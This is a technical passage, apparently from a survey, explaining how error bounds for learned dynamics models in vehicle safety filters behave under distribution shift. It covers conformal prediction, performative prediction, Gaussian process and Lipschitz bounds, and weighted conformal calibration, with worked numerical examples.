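A filter, unlike a rainy season, depends on which drives the engineers happened to record. If the calibration set contains a few unusually large errors, the margin is larger, and the car later visits different states. The distribution of the new inputs therefore depends on the calibration data.

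Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. It arises in three steps:

1. The data Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent draws from P_X × P_{Y|X}.
2. These data determine a new input distribution, for instance through an algorithm that uses a model fitted to them.
3. The new input comes from that distribution, and its outcome follows the unchanged relation P_{Y|X}.

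When the controller causes the shift, the new example depends on the old data. A proof that relies on the two being independent, as they are under ordinary covariate shift, therefore no longer applies.

Fannjiang and colleagues' main case is protein design. An engineer fits a model to predict a useful property of a protein, such as fluorescence, and then searches for sequences with a high predicted value. The search favours sequences that the model overrates. A safety filter can have the same effect, since it selects actions that the model predicts are safe, including any that look safe only because the model is wrong. Fannjiang and colleagues also list autonomous driving among their examples.

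Likelihood ratios that account for the dependence on the data restore the coverage guarantee. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that the resulting error bound for a given protein depends on the algorithm that proposed it, as well as on the model and the data. By the same reasoning, engineers can't calibrate a model of motion once and reuse the bound with any filter they like. The method also requires that the new inputs could have occurred in the old data, which rules out the example with u = −0.3. It also assumes that P_{Y|X} stays fixed, so it doesn't cover whole runs described only by their starting states.

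### Performative prediction

A broader framework allows both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes to change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank charges an applicant it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ.

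A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. In a safety filter, the margin r takes the place of θ, and a stable margin equals the (1−α)-quantile of the errors under the policy it creates. Such a margin would cover errors under that policy with probability at least 1−α, as the safety argument requires.

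A stable margin may not exist. In the example with the reversed action, more than a tenth of the runs have an error larger than r whichever margin r ≥ 0 the controller uses, so no margin gives 90% coverage under the policy it produces. For predictive models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if a small change in the model parameters θ changes the data distribution D(θ) only slightly. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose an iterative margin update that relies on a similar limit on how strongly the errors respond to the margin.

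Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows the role of this response in a simple formula. Suppose that the average outcome is αf\* + βf, where f is the current prediction, f\* is a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. (This α is a weight, not the permitted miscoverage.) Retraining with squared error gives

f_{t+1} = αf\* + βf_t.

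Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by β, so the distance halves when β = 0.5 and doubles when β = 2. The margins 1.34, 2.73 and 6.6 grow similarly, because each causes an error at least twice its own size.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong. But the penalty works by shrinking the predictions, so it could make a predicted margin too small to cover the errors.

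In Hardt's analysis, deployment can change how often each input occurs in almost any way without affecting the formula, as long as no input appears or disappears altogether. This is because his model can fit every input separately, so the best prediction for one input doesn't depend on how common the others are. But changes in how often each state occurs can affect a single safety margin used for all states.

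## Which error bounds do not depend on how often each state occurs?

Covariate shift can invalidate an error bound that holds only on average, but not one that holds in every state at once. Engineers can get such a bound by assuming that the machine's behaviour changes only gradually from one state to the next. Gaussian process and Lipschitz bounds rely on assumptions of this kind. Conformal prediction does not use such assumptions, so it can give useful protection only against shifts that engineers describe in advance.

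### Gaussian process bounds

Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements and also computes how uncertain each prediction is. Let f(x) be the part of a car's acceleration that the engineers' physical model leaves out, with x standing for the state and the action together. The method produces a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

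The probability applies to the whole statement, including "for all x". With probability at most δ, the noise in the recordings makes the bound fail in at least one state. Otherwise the bound holds in every state, wet or dry, however often the car visits it. The function f is fixed and only the measurement noise is random, so the statement doesn't involve the distribution of states. The theorem also lets each recorded state depend on earlier measurements, and the new states may depend on the recordings, so a filter that changes which states the car visits doesn't invalidate the bound.

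The standard deviation comes from

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − **k**(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x).

- k(x,x′) is the kernel, a function that describes how closely the values of f at x and x′ are related. A common choice is exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between x and x′, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which f can change substantially.
- **k**(x) lists the kernel values between x and each recorded state, and K contains the kernel values between all pairs of recorded states.
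- λ is the noise variance that the method assumes, and I is the identity matrix.

This formula doesn't use the measured values of f, so σ(x) depends only on where the recorded states lie. It is small when x is close to many of them. As x moves far from all of them, **k**(x) approaches zero and, for this kernel, σ(x) approaches 1.

The factor β turns the standard deviation into a guarantee. It requires a known limit B on the norm of f, which measures how large and how rough f is relative to the kernel. A function that rises and falls steeply within one length-scale has a large norm. Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of this form in 2010, and Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, made it much tighter with

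β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R bounds the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the given number of measurements could provide about f. For B = 2, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the 2017 formula gives β ≈ 6.2. The earlier formula gives about 700 at the 50th measurement, which is too large to be useful for control.

The quantity γ is hard to compute, and engineers often replaced β by a constant chosen by hand, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, use the recorded states themselves instead of γ. With λ = 1, their factor is

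β = B + R√(ln det(K + I) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the engineers take 99 measurements at almost the same state, with B = 2 m/s², R = 0.1 m/s² and δ = 0.05. Then β ≈ 2.33. The bound is 0.23 m/s² at the measured state, where σ = 0.1, but it rises to 1.85 m/s² one length-scale away and levels off at 2.33 m/s² far away. Far from the data, the bound adds nothing to what the engineers had already assumed, because with this kernel a norm of at most 2 implies that |f(x)| ≤ 2 m/s² everywhere.

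A safety filter that uses βσ(x) as its margin is more conservative in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, whereas a single conformal margin is the same in both.

### When the kernel or the norm is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested their bound on 50 generated functions of known norm, with 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements for each function. When the kernel was correct, the bound held everywhere in all repetitions, even with a permitted failure rate of 10%, so it was wider than necessary.

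But when the true length-scale was 0.2 and the method assumed 0.5, the bound failed more often than permitted for 2 of the 50 functions at a permitted rate of 10%, and for 13 at 0.01%. Assuming too short a length-scale is safer, since it allows for more complicated functions. But B must then be at least as large as the function's norm under the shorter length-scale, and that norm can be larger than the norm under the true one.

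These failures were easy to miss, because the researchers found no functions that violated the bound too often when they generated the test functions in the usual way, as sums of kernel functions. They also derived a bound that tolerates a limited error in the kernel. It held for every function, but its average width was about 95. If the functions had a norm of 2, as in the example they plot, their values already had to lie between −2 and 2.

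The limit B is harder still to justify. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024) study algorithms that tune a controller by trying only settings whose predicted performance stays above a safety threshold. As far as they know, every implementation of the best-known family of these algorithms used heuristics that void the theoretical guarantee. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive a limit on the norm from what they typically know about a machine, and experiments with an invalid limit led to significant safety violations.

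A finite set of measurements generally gives only an underestimate of a function's RKHS norm, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out. The function can always have a narrow spike between two measured states. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes a statistical overestimate of the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the algorithm that uses it. Such a guarantee still needs a further assumption to rule out such spikes.

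Choosing a very large B is safe but can make the bounds much wider. In an experiment in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), doubling B from 1200 to 2400 raised the average distance between the upper and lower Gaussian process bounds from 1090 to 2158. With the paper's own method, which assumes a strict limit on the noise and computes the narrowest bounds consistent with the data, the distance rose only from 20 to 24.

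If B is too small, the bound may hold in some states and fail in others. Covariate shift can then change how often the bound fails, because it changes how often the car visits each state.

### Lipschitz bounds

Lipschitz bounds need neither a kernel nor a norm. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the model error ε if moving a distance s from one input to another never changes the error by more than L · s. If the engineers know the error at a recorded input xᵢ, then at any other input x

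‖ε(x)‖ ≤ ‖ε(xᵢ)‖ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

The bound holds for every recorded input, so the engineers can use whichever input gives the smallest bound, as *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) does. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bound for a whole region. The largest error at a recorded input is 0.1161, no point in the region is more than 0.3633 from a recorded input, and L = 0.1919. The error anywhere in the region is therefore at most 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633 ≈ 0.186.

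The next table compares the two kinds of bound, using the Gaussian process example above. A limit of 2 on the norm implies that f changes by at most 2 m/s² per length-scale, so the Lipschitz column uses L = 2. That column applies to a model that predicts the same value everywhere and has an error of at most 0.23 m/s² at the measured state.

| Distance from the data, in length-scales | Gaussian process bound (m/s²) | Lipschitz bound (m/s²) |
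|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 20.23 |

The Lipschitz bound grows without limit because it restricts only how fast the error changes, not how large it can become, but it needs a weaker assumption. With the usual smooth kernels, every function with a finite norm has a Lipschitz constant, as Chowdhury and Gopalan note, but many functions with a Lipschitz constant have no finite norm. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that both quantities are unknown in practice, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm.

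Knuth and colleagues estimate L by drawing many random pairs of inputs and recording the steepest slope within any pair. They repeat this many times, fit an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes, and take the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's maximum. This estimate exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, though strictly only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. Their full safety guarantee needs three such constants, so a probability of 95% for each gives about 86% overall. If the estimates are right, the guarantee holds for all time, not just for one run.

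The estimate of L is valid only in the region that the samples cover, and L can be larger outside it. The machine must also be deterministic, because if the same input can produce two different outcomes, the slope between them is infinite.

The example with the reversed action shows how much the bound depends on the sampling. The error there has size (2 + x)|u|, and every recorded action is −0.3. For states from 0 to 1 and actions from −0.3 to 1.34, the true Lipschitz constant is about 3.3. With this constant, any increase in u raises the margin by more than it raises the left-hand side of the constraint, so the filter finds no admissible action. The engineers would at least learn that their data can't support the filter. But if they estimate L from the recordings, where u never changes, the largest slope they can find is 0.3. At x = 0, the filter then outputs u ≈ 0.99 with a margin of 0.99.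 The true error is 1.97, and the system leaves the safe set as before.

### Why coverage at every state needs an assumption

These assumptions are needed because conformal prediction cannot guarantee coverage at every state from the data alone and still give informative prediction sets. A state with an extreme outcome may be too rare to appear in the calibration set, so the data cannot rule it out. As a result, when the outcome is numerical and the state varies continuously, any method with such a guarantee produces prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every state, however large the calibration set. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved early versions of this result.

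Gaussian process and Lipschitz bounds avoid this because the absurd outcome would be a spike in f, which a limit on the norm or slope excludes. The theorem also does not apply to states that recur exactly. If the state were only "wet" or "dry", a method could use past wet examples to bound the error on each new one.

One compromise is to require coverage in every group of states that makes up at least a share p of the total, instead of at every single state. Calibrating with an allowed miscoverage of αp is enough, because if at most αp of all examples are misses, a group of share p or more has a miss rate of at most α. For α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, this means using a more conservative 99% bound to get 90% coverage in each group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can do essentially better without further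 assumptions, because the guarantee has to hold for every such group, even an arbitrary collection of unrelated states.

### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of state

The cost is much lower if the engineers choose the groups in advance. In the two-region example, they can compute one threshold from the dry-road scores and another from the wet-road scores. With 900 dry and 100 wet examples and α = 0.1, the bound is the 811th smallest score on dry roads and the 91st smallest on wet roads. Vovk proves that the miss rate is then at most α in each category. If a share b of the states in deployment are wet, the total miscoverage is at most

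(1 − b) × 0.10 + b × 0.10 = 0.10,

whatever the value of b. Compared with the single threshold, the car becomes less cautious on dry roads and more cautious on wet ones.

This works only if nothing changes within each group. If the wet roads in calibration had shallow puddles and those in deployment have deep ones, the wet-road threshold can fail just as the single threshold did. Smaller groups reduce this problem but require more data overall. Each group needs at least nine examples for a finite bound at α = 0.1, so 100 groups need at least 900. Icy roads have no examples, so their bound is infinite and the filter has no admissible action on ice. A single threshold would have given the filter a finite margin there, but without any icy-road data to support it.

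Grouping doesn't solve the problem of shift that the controller itself causes. If each example is a whole run, and the runs are grouped by starting state, a new filter can change the scores within every group.

### Coverage over a chosen class of shifts

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this idea from groups to a wider class of shifts. Exact coverage at every state is equivalent to exact coverage under every reweighting of the states. The method requires coverage only under reweightings in a class that the engineer chooses.

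Suppose the engineer is concerned about wet roads and night driving. The threshold then becomes a function g(x) with three adjustable numbers: a base value, an amount to add on wet roads, and an amount to add at night.

1. Add the new state to the n calibration examples, with a guess S for its unknown score.
2. Choose the three numbers in g to minimise the total pinball loss over all n + 1 examples. This loss charges 1 − α per unit for a score above the threshold and α per unit for a score below it. With a single constant threshold, minimising it gives the (1−α)-quantile.
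3. Accept the guess S if S ≤ g(x) at the new state.
4. Repeat for other guesses, and use the largest accepted one as the bound. A faster algorithm makes it unnecessary to try every value.

At the minimum, a small change in any of the three numbers doesn't reduce the loss. Leaving aside scores that lie exactly on the threshold, this implies

Σ f(Xᵢ)(1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1−α)) = 0

for every reweighting f in the class, where the sum runs over all n + 1 examples and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, the examples within the threshold carry a share 1 − α of the total weight. If the guess equals the true score, the new example is exchangeable with the others, so this share carries over to it as a probability.

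In the example, coverage is at least 90% over all states, on wet roads, at night, and under any non-negative combination of these weights, such as a place with twice as many wet roads. The engineer doesn't need to know which of these shifts will occur, as they would when weighting by a likelihood ratio. The groups can overlap, but coverage on wet roads at night is guaranteed only if the engineer adds that combination as a separate group.

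The protection need not make the bound much too wide. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in a group exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share. With three groups, 999 calibration examples, a 10% share of night driving and a 90% target, coverage at night is at most 93%. Adding the new state to the fit also matters. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fitted without the new state had coverage noticeably below the target, even with only 5% to 10% as many parameters as examples.

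If the class is too rich, the impossibility result applies again. With n + 1 or more adjustable numbers, g can pass through every score, so the method accepts every guess and the bound is infinite. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on complicated thresholds. Coverage can then fall short of 90% under some shifts, but the method estimates the shortfall for any shift. In a simulated example, the estimates matched the observed coverage.

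The main practical difficulty is choosing the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this requires knowing precisely which shifts to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets larger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to reweightings of inputs and outcomes together, which could include some changes in how a machine responds, but the engineer still has to specify the possible changes beforehand.

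### Scores scaled by predicted uncertainty

Engineers can also adapt the bound to the state by changing the score to the size of the error divided by a predicted scale ŝ(x), such as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process. If calibrating this score gives the threshold q, the bound in state x is q · ŝ(x), which is wider where the predicted scale is larger.

Covariate shift cannot reduce coverage if the ratio of the error to its predicted scale ŝ(x) has the same distribution in every state. But calibration checks the predicted scale only on average over the old mix of states. Suppose that errors follow an exponential distribution and that ŝ(x) equals the average error in every calibrated state. The bound then fails 10% of the time. If errors on icy roads are twice as large as predicted, it fails there 32% of the time, and if they are three times as large, it fails 46% of the time.

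The choice of scale matters most where data are scarce. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) observes that standard scores mainly capture randomness in the outcome, so the intervals can be misleadingly narrow in regions with little training data. Its method adds a measure of the model's own uncertainty to the score, which widens the intervals there. With finite data, the method still guarantees only marginal coverage, so the wider interval may still be too narrow on ice.

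Engineers must also fit the scale on data other than the calibration scores. *SimplexUQ* (2026) constructs an example in which fitting it on those scores reduces coverage to exactly 50%, below the target. The scale at each calibration state is that state's own error, so every ratio of error to scale is 1, and so is the threshold. The scale at a new state is the error of one of the calibration states, chosen without regard to its size. The bound holds only if the new error is no larger than that one, which happens half the time.

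## Can the calibration data be reweighted to match deployment?

Separate thresholds for wet and dry roads work under any mix of the two, but the engineers have to sort the states into a few groups beforehand. If they know how the mix of states has changed, they can instead give some calibration scores more weight than others, even when the state varies continuously. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this method, called weighted conformal prediction, restores the coverage guarantee.

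### The weighted quantile

The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio, w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X(x), which is the probability (or density) of x in deployment divided by its probability (or density) in calibration. Computing the bound for a new input x then takes four steps.

1. Compute the weight of each of the n calibration inputs and of the new input.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
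3. Assign each calibration example's share to its score. Assign the new input's share to infinity, because its score is still unknown.
4. Take as the bound the smallest score that leaves a share of at most α above it.

If all weights are equal, every share is 1/(n+1), and these steps give the ordinary conformal bound.

In the two-region example, suppose the calibration set has 90 dry-road and 10 wet-road examples, and half of the states in deployment are wet. Each dry example then has weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, and each wet example has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The total weight is 50 for each region, which matches the even split in deployment.

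Now the car meets a new wet state. The weights sum to 105, so infinity gets 4.76% of the total weight, as does each wet score, while each dry score gets 0.53%. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of the weight can lie above the bound. Infinity takes up 4.76%, which leaves room for one wet score but not two. If the largest scores all come from wet roads, the bound is therefore the second-largest wet score. The ordinary rule would use the tenth-largest of the 100 scores.

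The guarantee is still marginal, so the bound could fail in 15% of wet states and 5% of dry ones.

### Why the guarantee returns

The ordinary proof relies on the new example being equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. This isn't true under covariate shift, but the new probabilities are easy to compute.

Suppose someone shuffles the new example in with the calibration examples, and the engineers see all n + 1 without knowing which one is new. Let p and q be the densities of the inputs in calibration and deployment. If example i is the new one, the density of the whole collection is

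q(xᵢ) · ∏_{j≠i} p(xⱼ) · ∏_j p(yⱼ|xⱼ) = w(xᵢ) · ∏_j p(xⱼ) p(yⱼ|xⱼ).

The product on the right is the same for every i, so the probability that example i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ). In the two-region case, each wet example is nine times as likely to be the new one as a dry example.

The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. It lies at or below their weighted (1−α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α. The engineers don't know the new score, so they replace it with infinity. The argument still holds because raising a value that is already above a quantile doesn't change the quantile.

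In the proof, the factors p(yⱼ|xⱼ) cancel only if the relation between input and outcome is the same in calibration and deployment, so the result no longer holds if, for example, a brake has worn since calibration. The new example must also be independent of the calibration data, and it isn't if those data determined the filter. Finally, every input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in calibration, because otherwise w is infinite for some inputs.

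The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels when computing each example's share of the total weight. But Tibshirani and colleagues note that the usual upper limit on coverage doesn't hold for weighted data without further conditions. A single example can have a large share, so the bound can jump from one score to a much larger one and be wider than necessary.

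### Effective sample size and infinite bounds

Unequal weights make the bound depend on fewer examples. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

For the 90 dry and 10 wet examples, this gives 100² / (90 × 0.556² + 10 × 5²) = 10,000 / 277.8 = 36. The 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 36 examples recorded in the rainy place.

The next table shows how the downside of reweighting grows with the shift. The last column gives the bound for a new wet state when the largest scores all come from wet roads.

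| Share of wet states in deployment | Weight of a dry example | Weight of a wet example | Effective sample size | Bound for a new wet state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100 | tenth-largest score |
| 30% | 0.778 | 3 | 69 | third-largest score |
| 50% | 0.556 | 5 | 36 | second-largest score |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | largest score |

If the new input's own share exceeds α, the scores can't supply the remaining 1 − α, and the bound is infinite. This happens when

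w(x) > (α/(1−α)) · Σ w(Xᵢ).

With α = 0.1, the limit is one ninth of the total calibration weight. The weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, so their total is close to n, and the limit is a ratio of about 11 with 100 examples and about 111 with 1,000. If snowy roads make up 1% of the calibration data and 20% of deployment, their ratio is 20. This exceeds the limit for 100 examples, so the bound on snow is infinite and the safety filter has no admissible action there.

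With a smaller α, the calibration weights must have a larger total for the bound to be finite. If the engineers divide an error allowance of 10% evenly among 20 time steps, α is 0.5% at each step, and a wet state with weight 5 has a finite bound only if the calibration weights add up to at least 995.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from airfoils (wing sections). The task is to predict the sound level from five inputs, including frequency and air speed. They split the data at random 5,000 times, each time fitting a linear model on a quarter of the data, calibrating on another quarter and testing on the remaining half.

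They created the shift by resampling the test half with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the log of the frequency and x₅ is the log of a thickness measurement. This changes how often each input occurs but not the noise that goes with it, and it means the true ratio is known. They aimed for 90% coverage.

| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | no shift | 90.2% |
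| Ordinary conformal prediction | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratio | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, ratio estimated by logistic regression | shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, ratio estimated by random forests | shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. To find out why, the researchers computed the effective sample size in each split and ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with only that many calibration examples. Coverage varied almost as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

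The weighted intervals were longer than these ordinary ones, even though the effective sample size was the same. The linear model had been fitted to the old mix of inputs, and weighting the calibration scores doesn't improve its predictions on the new mix. Engineers who expect a shift can also reweight the data they use to fit the model.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) reused this shift in 1,000 trials in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*. They extend weighting from a single bound to a full predictive distribution, which would let an engineer find the probability of an error of any size. They conjecture that this extension is valid but do not prove it, and their simulations support the conjecture.

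### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Engineers sometimes know the ratio exactly, for instance when they chose both the old and the new policy, but they usually have to estimate it. They can do this without measuring any errors in deployment, because the ratio depends only on the inputs.

The usual method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If p̂(x) is its estimated probability that x comes from deployment, the weight is

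ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

Suppose the engineers have 100 calibration states, 10 of them wet, and 100 deployment states, 50 of them wet. The odds that a wet state came from deployment are 50/10 = 5, and the odds for a dry state are 50/90 = 0.556. These odds are the same as the earlier weights. With ten times as many deployment states, both odds would be ten times as large, but each state's share of the total weight would be the same.

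In the airfoil experiment, the random forest's estimated probability p̂ that an input came from the shifted set was 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues clipped p̂ to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. Some of the random-forest intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. Logistic regression also had an advantage because it assumes the same exponential form for the ratio that the researchers used to create the shift.

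Estimating the weights gets harder as the number of inputs grows. When the inputs are texts given to a language-model classifier, a few examples can end up with almost all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a remedy for shifts with a simple cause. Suppose a car's state has many components, but only the frequency of each kind of weather has changed, and within each kind the states occur in the same proportions as before. The ratio for the full state is then the ratio of the weather frequencies. The engineers need to record the weather during calibration, but for deployment they only need to know how common each kind of weather is.

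### What estimation errors cost

Suppose the classifier gives wet states a weight of 4 instead of 5, and dry states 0.667 instead of 0.556, as if only 40% of the deployment states were wet. According to a result by Lei and Candès, which Pournaderi (2026) cites in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, the average coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error of the weights. Here that is

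½ (0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.10.

So the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%, but the actual loss is smaller. With a large calibration set, the bound fails in 10% of states when 40% of them are wet. In the worst case, all the failures are on wet roads, so the bound fails in 25% of wet states. If half the states are wet in deployment, it then fails in 12.5% of all states.

Pournaderi shows more generally that an error in the weights matters only to the extent that it is related to the score. In one simulation with five inputs, logistic regression on 250 to 4,000 inputs from each source produced a mix that differed from the true one by 2 to 6 percentage points in total variation, which changed coverage by at most 0.5 points. A more flexible estimator, based on kernel densities, was off by 19 points in total variation but only 0.3 points in coverage. However, its largest weight was about 36, compared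 with a true maximum of 4.07, so it was useless for the stricter guarantee described in the next part.

Clipping reduces large weights but introduces a known error. Pournaderi considers a rare group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of deployment, so its weight is about 21. If the engineers clip all weights at 1, they misplace about one percentage point of probability. They can compensate by aiming for 96% coverage instead of 95%, and no example then counts for much more than any other. When the rare group matters for safety, though, part of the 5% error allowance goes to exactly those states.

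Doubly robust calibration also estimates the miss rate m(x) in each state, so that an error in one estimate can be offset by accuracy in the other. For a given threshold, the standard doubly robust estimate of miscoverage in deployment is

average of m̂(X) over deployment inputs + average of ŵ(X) · (M − m̂(X)) over calibration examples,

where M is 1 if the example's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. If m̂ is correct, the second average is zero up to sampling noise, whatever the weights. If ŵ is correct, the second average removes the error of the first. The engineers then look for the threshold at which the estimate equals α.

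Take the original threshold, which fails in 5% of dry and 55% of wet states and therefore in 30% of deployment states.

- With the wrong weights above, reweighting alone gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 25%.
- A model that puts the miss rates at 5% and 45% also gives 25%.
- Combining the two gives 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 29%.

Each estimate alone is wrong by five points, and the combination is wrong by one, because the two errors multiply. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen use a doubly robust construction to set prediction bounds under an unknown covariate shift. Pournaderi notes that the guarantee for this construction is asymptotic, so coverage approaches the target as the data grow. Weighted conformal prediction with the true ratio, by contrast, has a guarantee for any sample size.

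### Coverage for the calibration set at hand

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, and weighting makes the coverage from any single set less reliable. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, showed on four public data sets that extreme coverage values become more common under weighting. They also derived limits on how far coverage can fall for a given set. These limits grow with the largest ratio of deployment density to calibration density. They show how coverage improves with more data, but they contain an unknown constant, so they can't be used to certify a particular system.

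In September 2026, Pournaderi published limits without unknown constants. The starting point is that the plain weighted quantile has a miscoverage centred on α, so for large n it is above α for about half of all calibration sets. As without a shift, the remedy is to take a slightly higher quantile. For coverage to reach 1 − α with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, the increase has to be roughly

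√(2 ln(1/δ) σ² / n), with σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)Λ.

K² is the average weight in deployment. Λ is α times the average weight over the fraction α of deployment states with the largest weights. Λ covers the worst case, in which the bound fails only in those states.

For the two regions, K² = 2.78 and Λ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so σ² = 0.43. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Pournaderi's full formula gives an increase of 5.4 percentage points, so the engineers must use the 95.4% quantile to certify 90% coverage. Without a shift, the same formula gives 2.4 points. An older type of limit, proportional to the largest weight, gives 19 points, which is more than the allowance of 10. With 100 examples, the increase from Pournaderi's formula also exceeds the allowance, so the certified bound is infinite. It becomes finite at about 330 examples.

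The argument behind the formula bounds the probability that a threshold set at the raised quantile level β covers less than 1 − α of deployment. Such a threshold must lie below the true (1−α)-quantile of the deployment scores, which is a fixed number. The calibration scores below that number must then have a weighted share of at least β, although their expected share is at most 1 − α. Whether this happens depends on a sum of independent, bounded terms, and standard inequalities limit the probability that such a sum is far from its mean.

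Pournaderi tested the method with 2,000 calibration examples, a 95% target and largest ratios from 1 to 6. The plain weighted bound fell short of the target in 48% to 53% of the calibration sets. The best version of the raised quantile fell short in at most 1.2%, but its bounds were 7% to 16% wider.

An alternative is rejection sampling, which Park and colleagues proposed earlier. It keeps each calibration example with probability w(Xᵢ)/B, where B is the largest possible weight, so that the remaining examples have the deployment mix. In the two-region example, it keeps all 10 wet examples and on average 10 of the 90 dry ones. The selection is random, so two engineers with the same data can get different margins. In the same tests, rejection sampling's bounds were only 5% to 12% wider than the plain ones. But when only rare states had large weights, the raised quantile gave narrower bounds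 than rejection sampling if neither method clipped the weights. With clipping, rejection sampling was better with small calibration sets, and the raised quantile was usually better with 20,000 examples.

A better rule for choosing the threshold can't remove this error entirely. Pournaderi proves that for every rule that sets a single threshold, there are score distributions for which coverage misses the target by an amount proportional to √(K²α(1−α)/n) with substantial probability, where K² depends only on the shift.

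### Weights in predictive control

Likelihood ratios are infinite in regions without calibration data, so they can't be used there. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses a different kind of weight to steer a machine through such regions. Its controller uses model predictive control. It plans 15 steps ahead with a learned model, carries out the first action and then plans again.

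For each planned step, the controller needs a bound on the model error. It gives a recorded example at distance dᵢ from the planned state and action the weight

wᵢ = ρ^(dᵢ), with ρ between 0 and 1,

and gives the planned step itself a weight of 1. The bound is then the weighted quantile, as before. A second neural network predicts the typical size and direction of the errors near the planned step, so the bound is an ellipsoid, wider in some directions than in others. From these ellipsoids, the controller computes how far the machine could drift from the plan, and it keeps that whole range clear of obstacles.

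These weights measure similarity, not how much more common a state has become, so the proof for likelihood ratios doesn't apply. The guarantee comes from a weighted version of the result by Barber and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty for the difference between the old and new scores. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the score distributions at two inputs is at most ε times the distance between the inputs. The penalty at the planned step is then at most

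2ε · Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the share of example i. There is a further penalty because the machine may drift from the planned state. Like the Lipschitz bounds, this approach replaces knowledge of the new mix with an assumption about smoothness.

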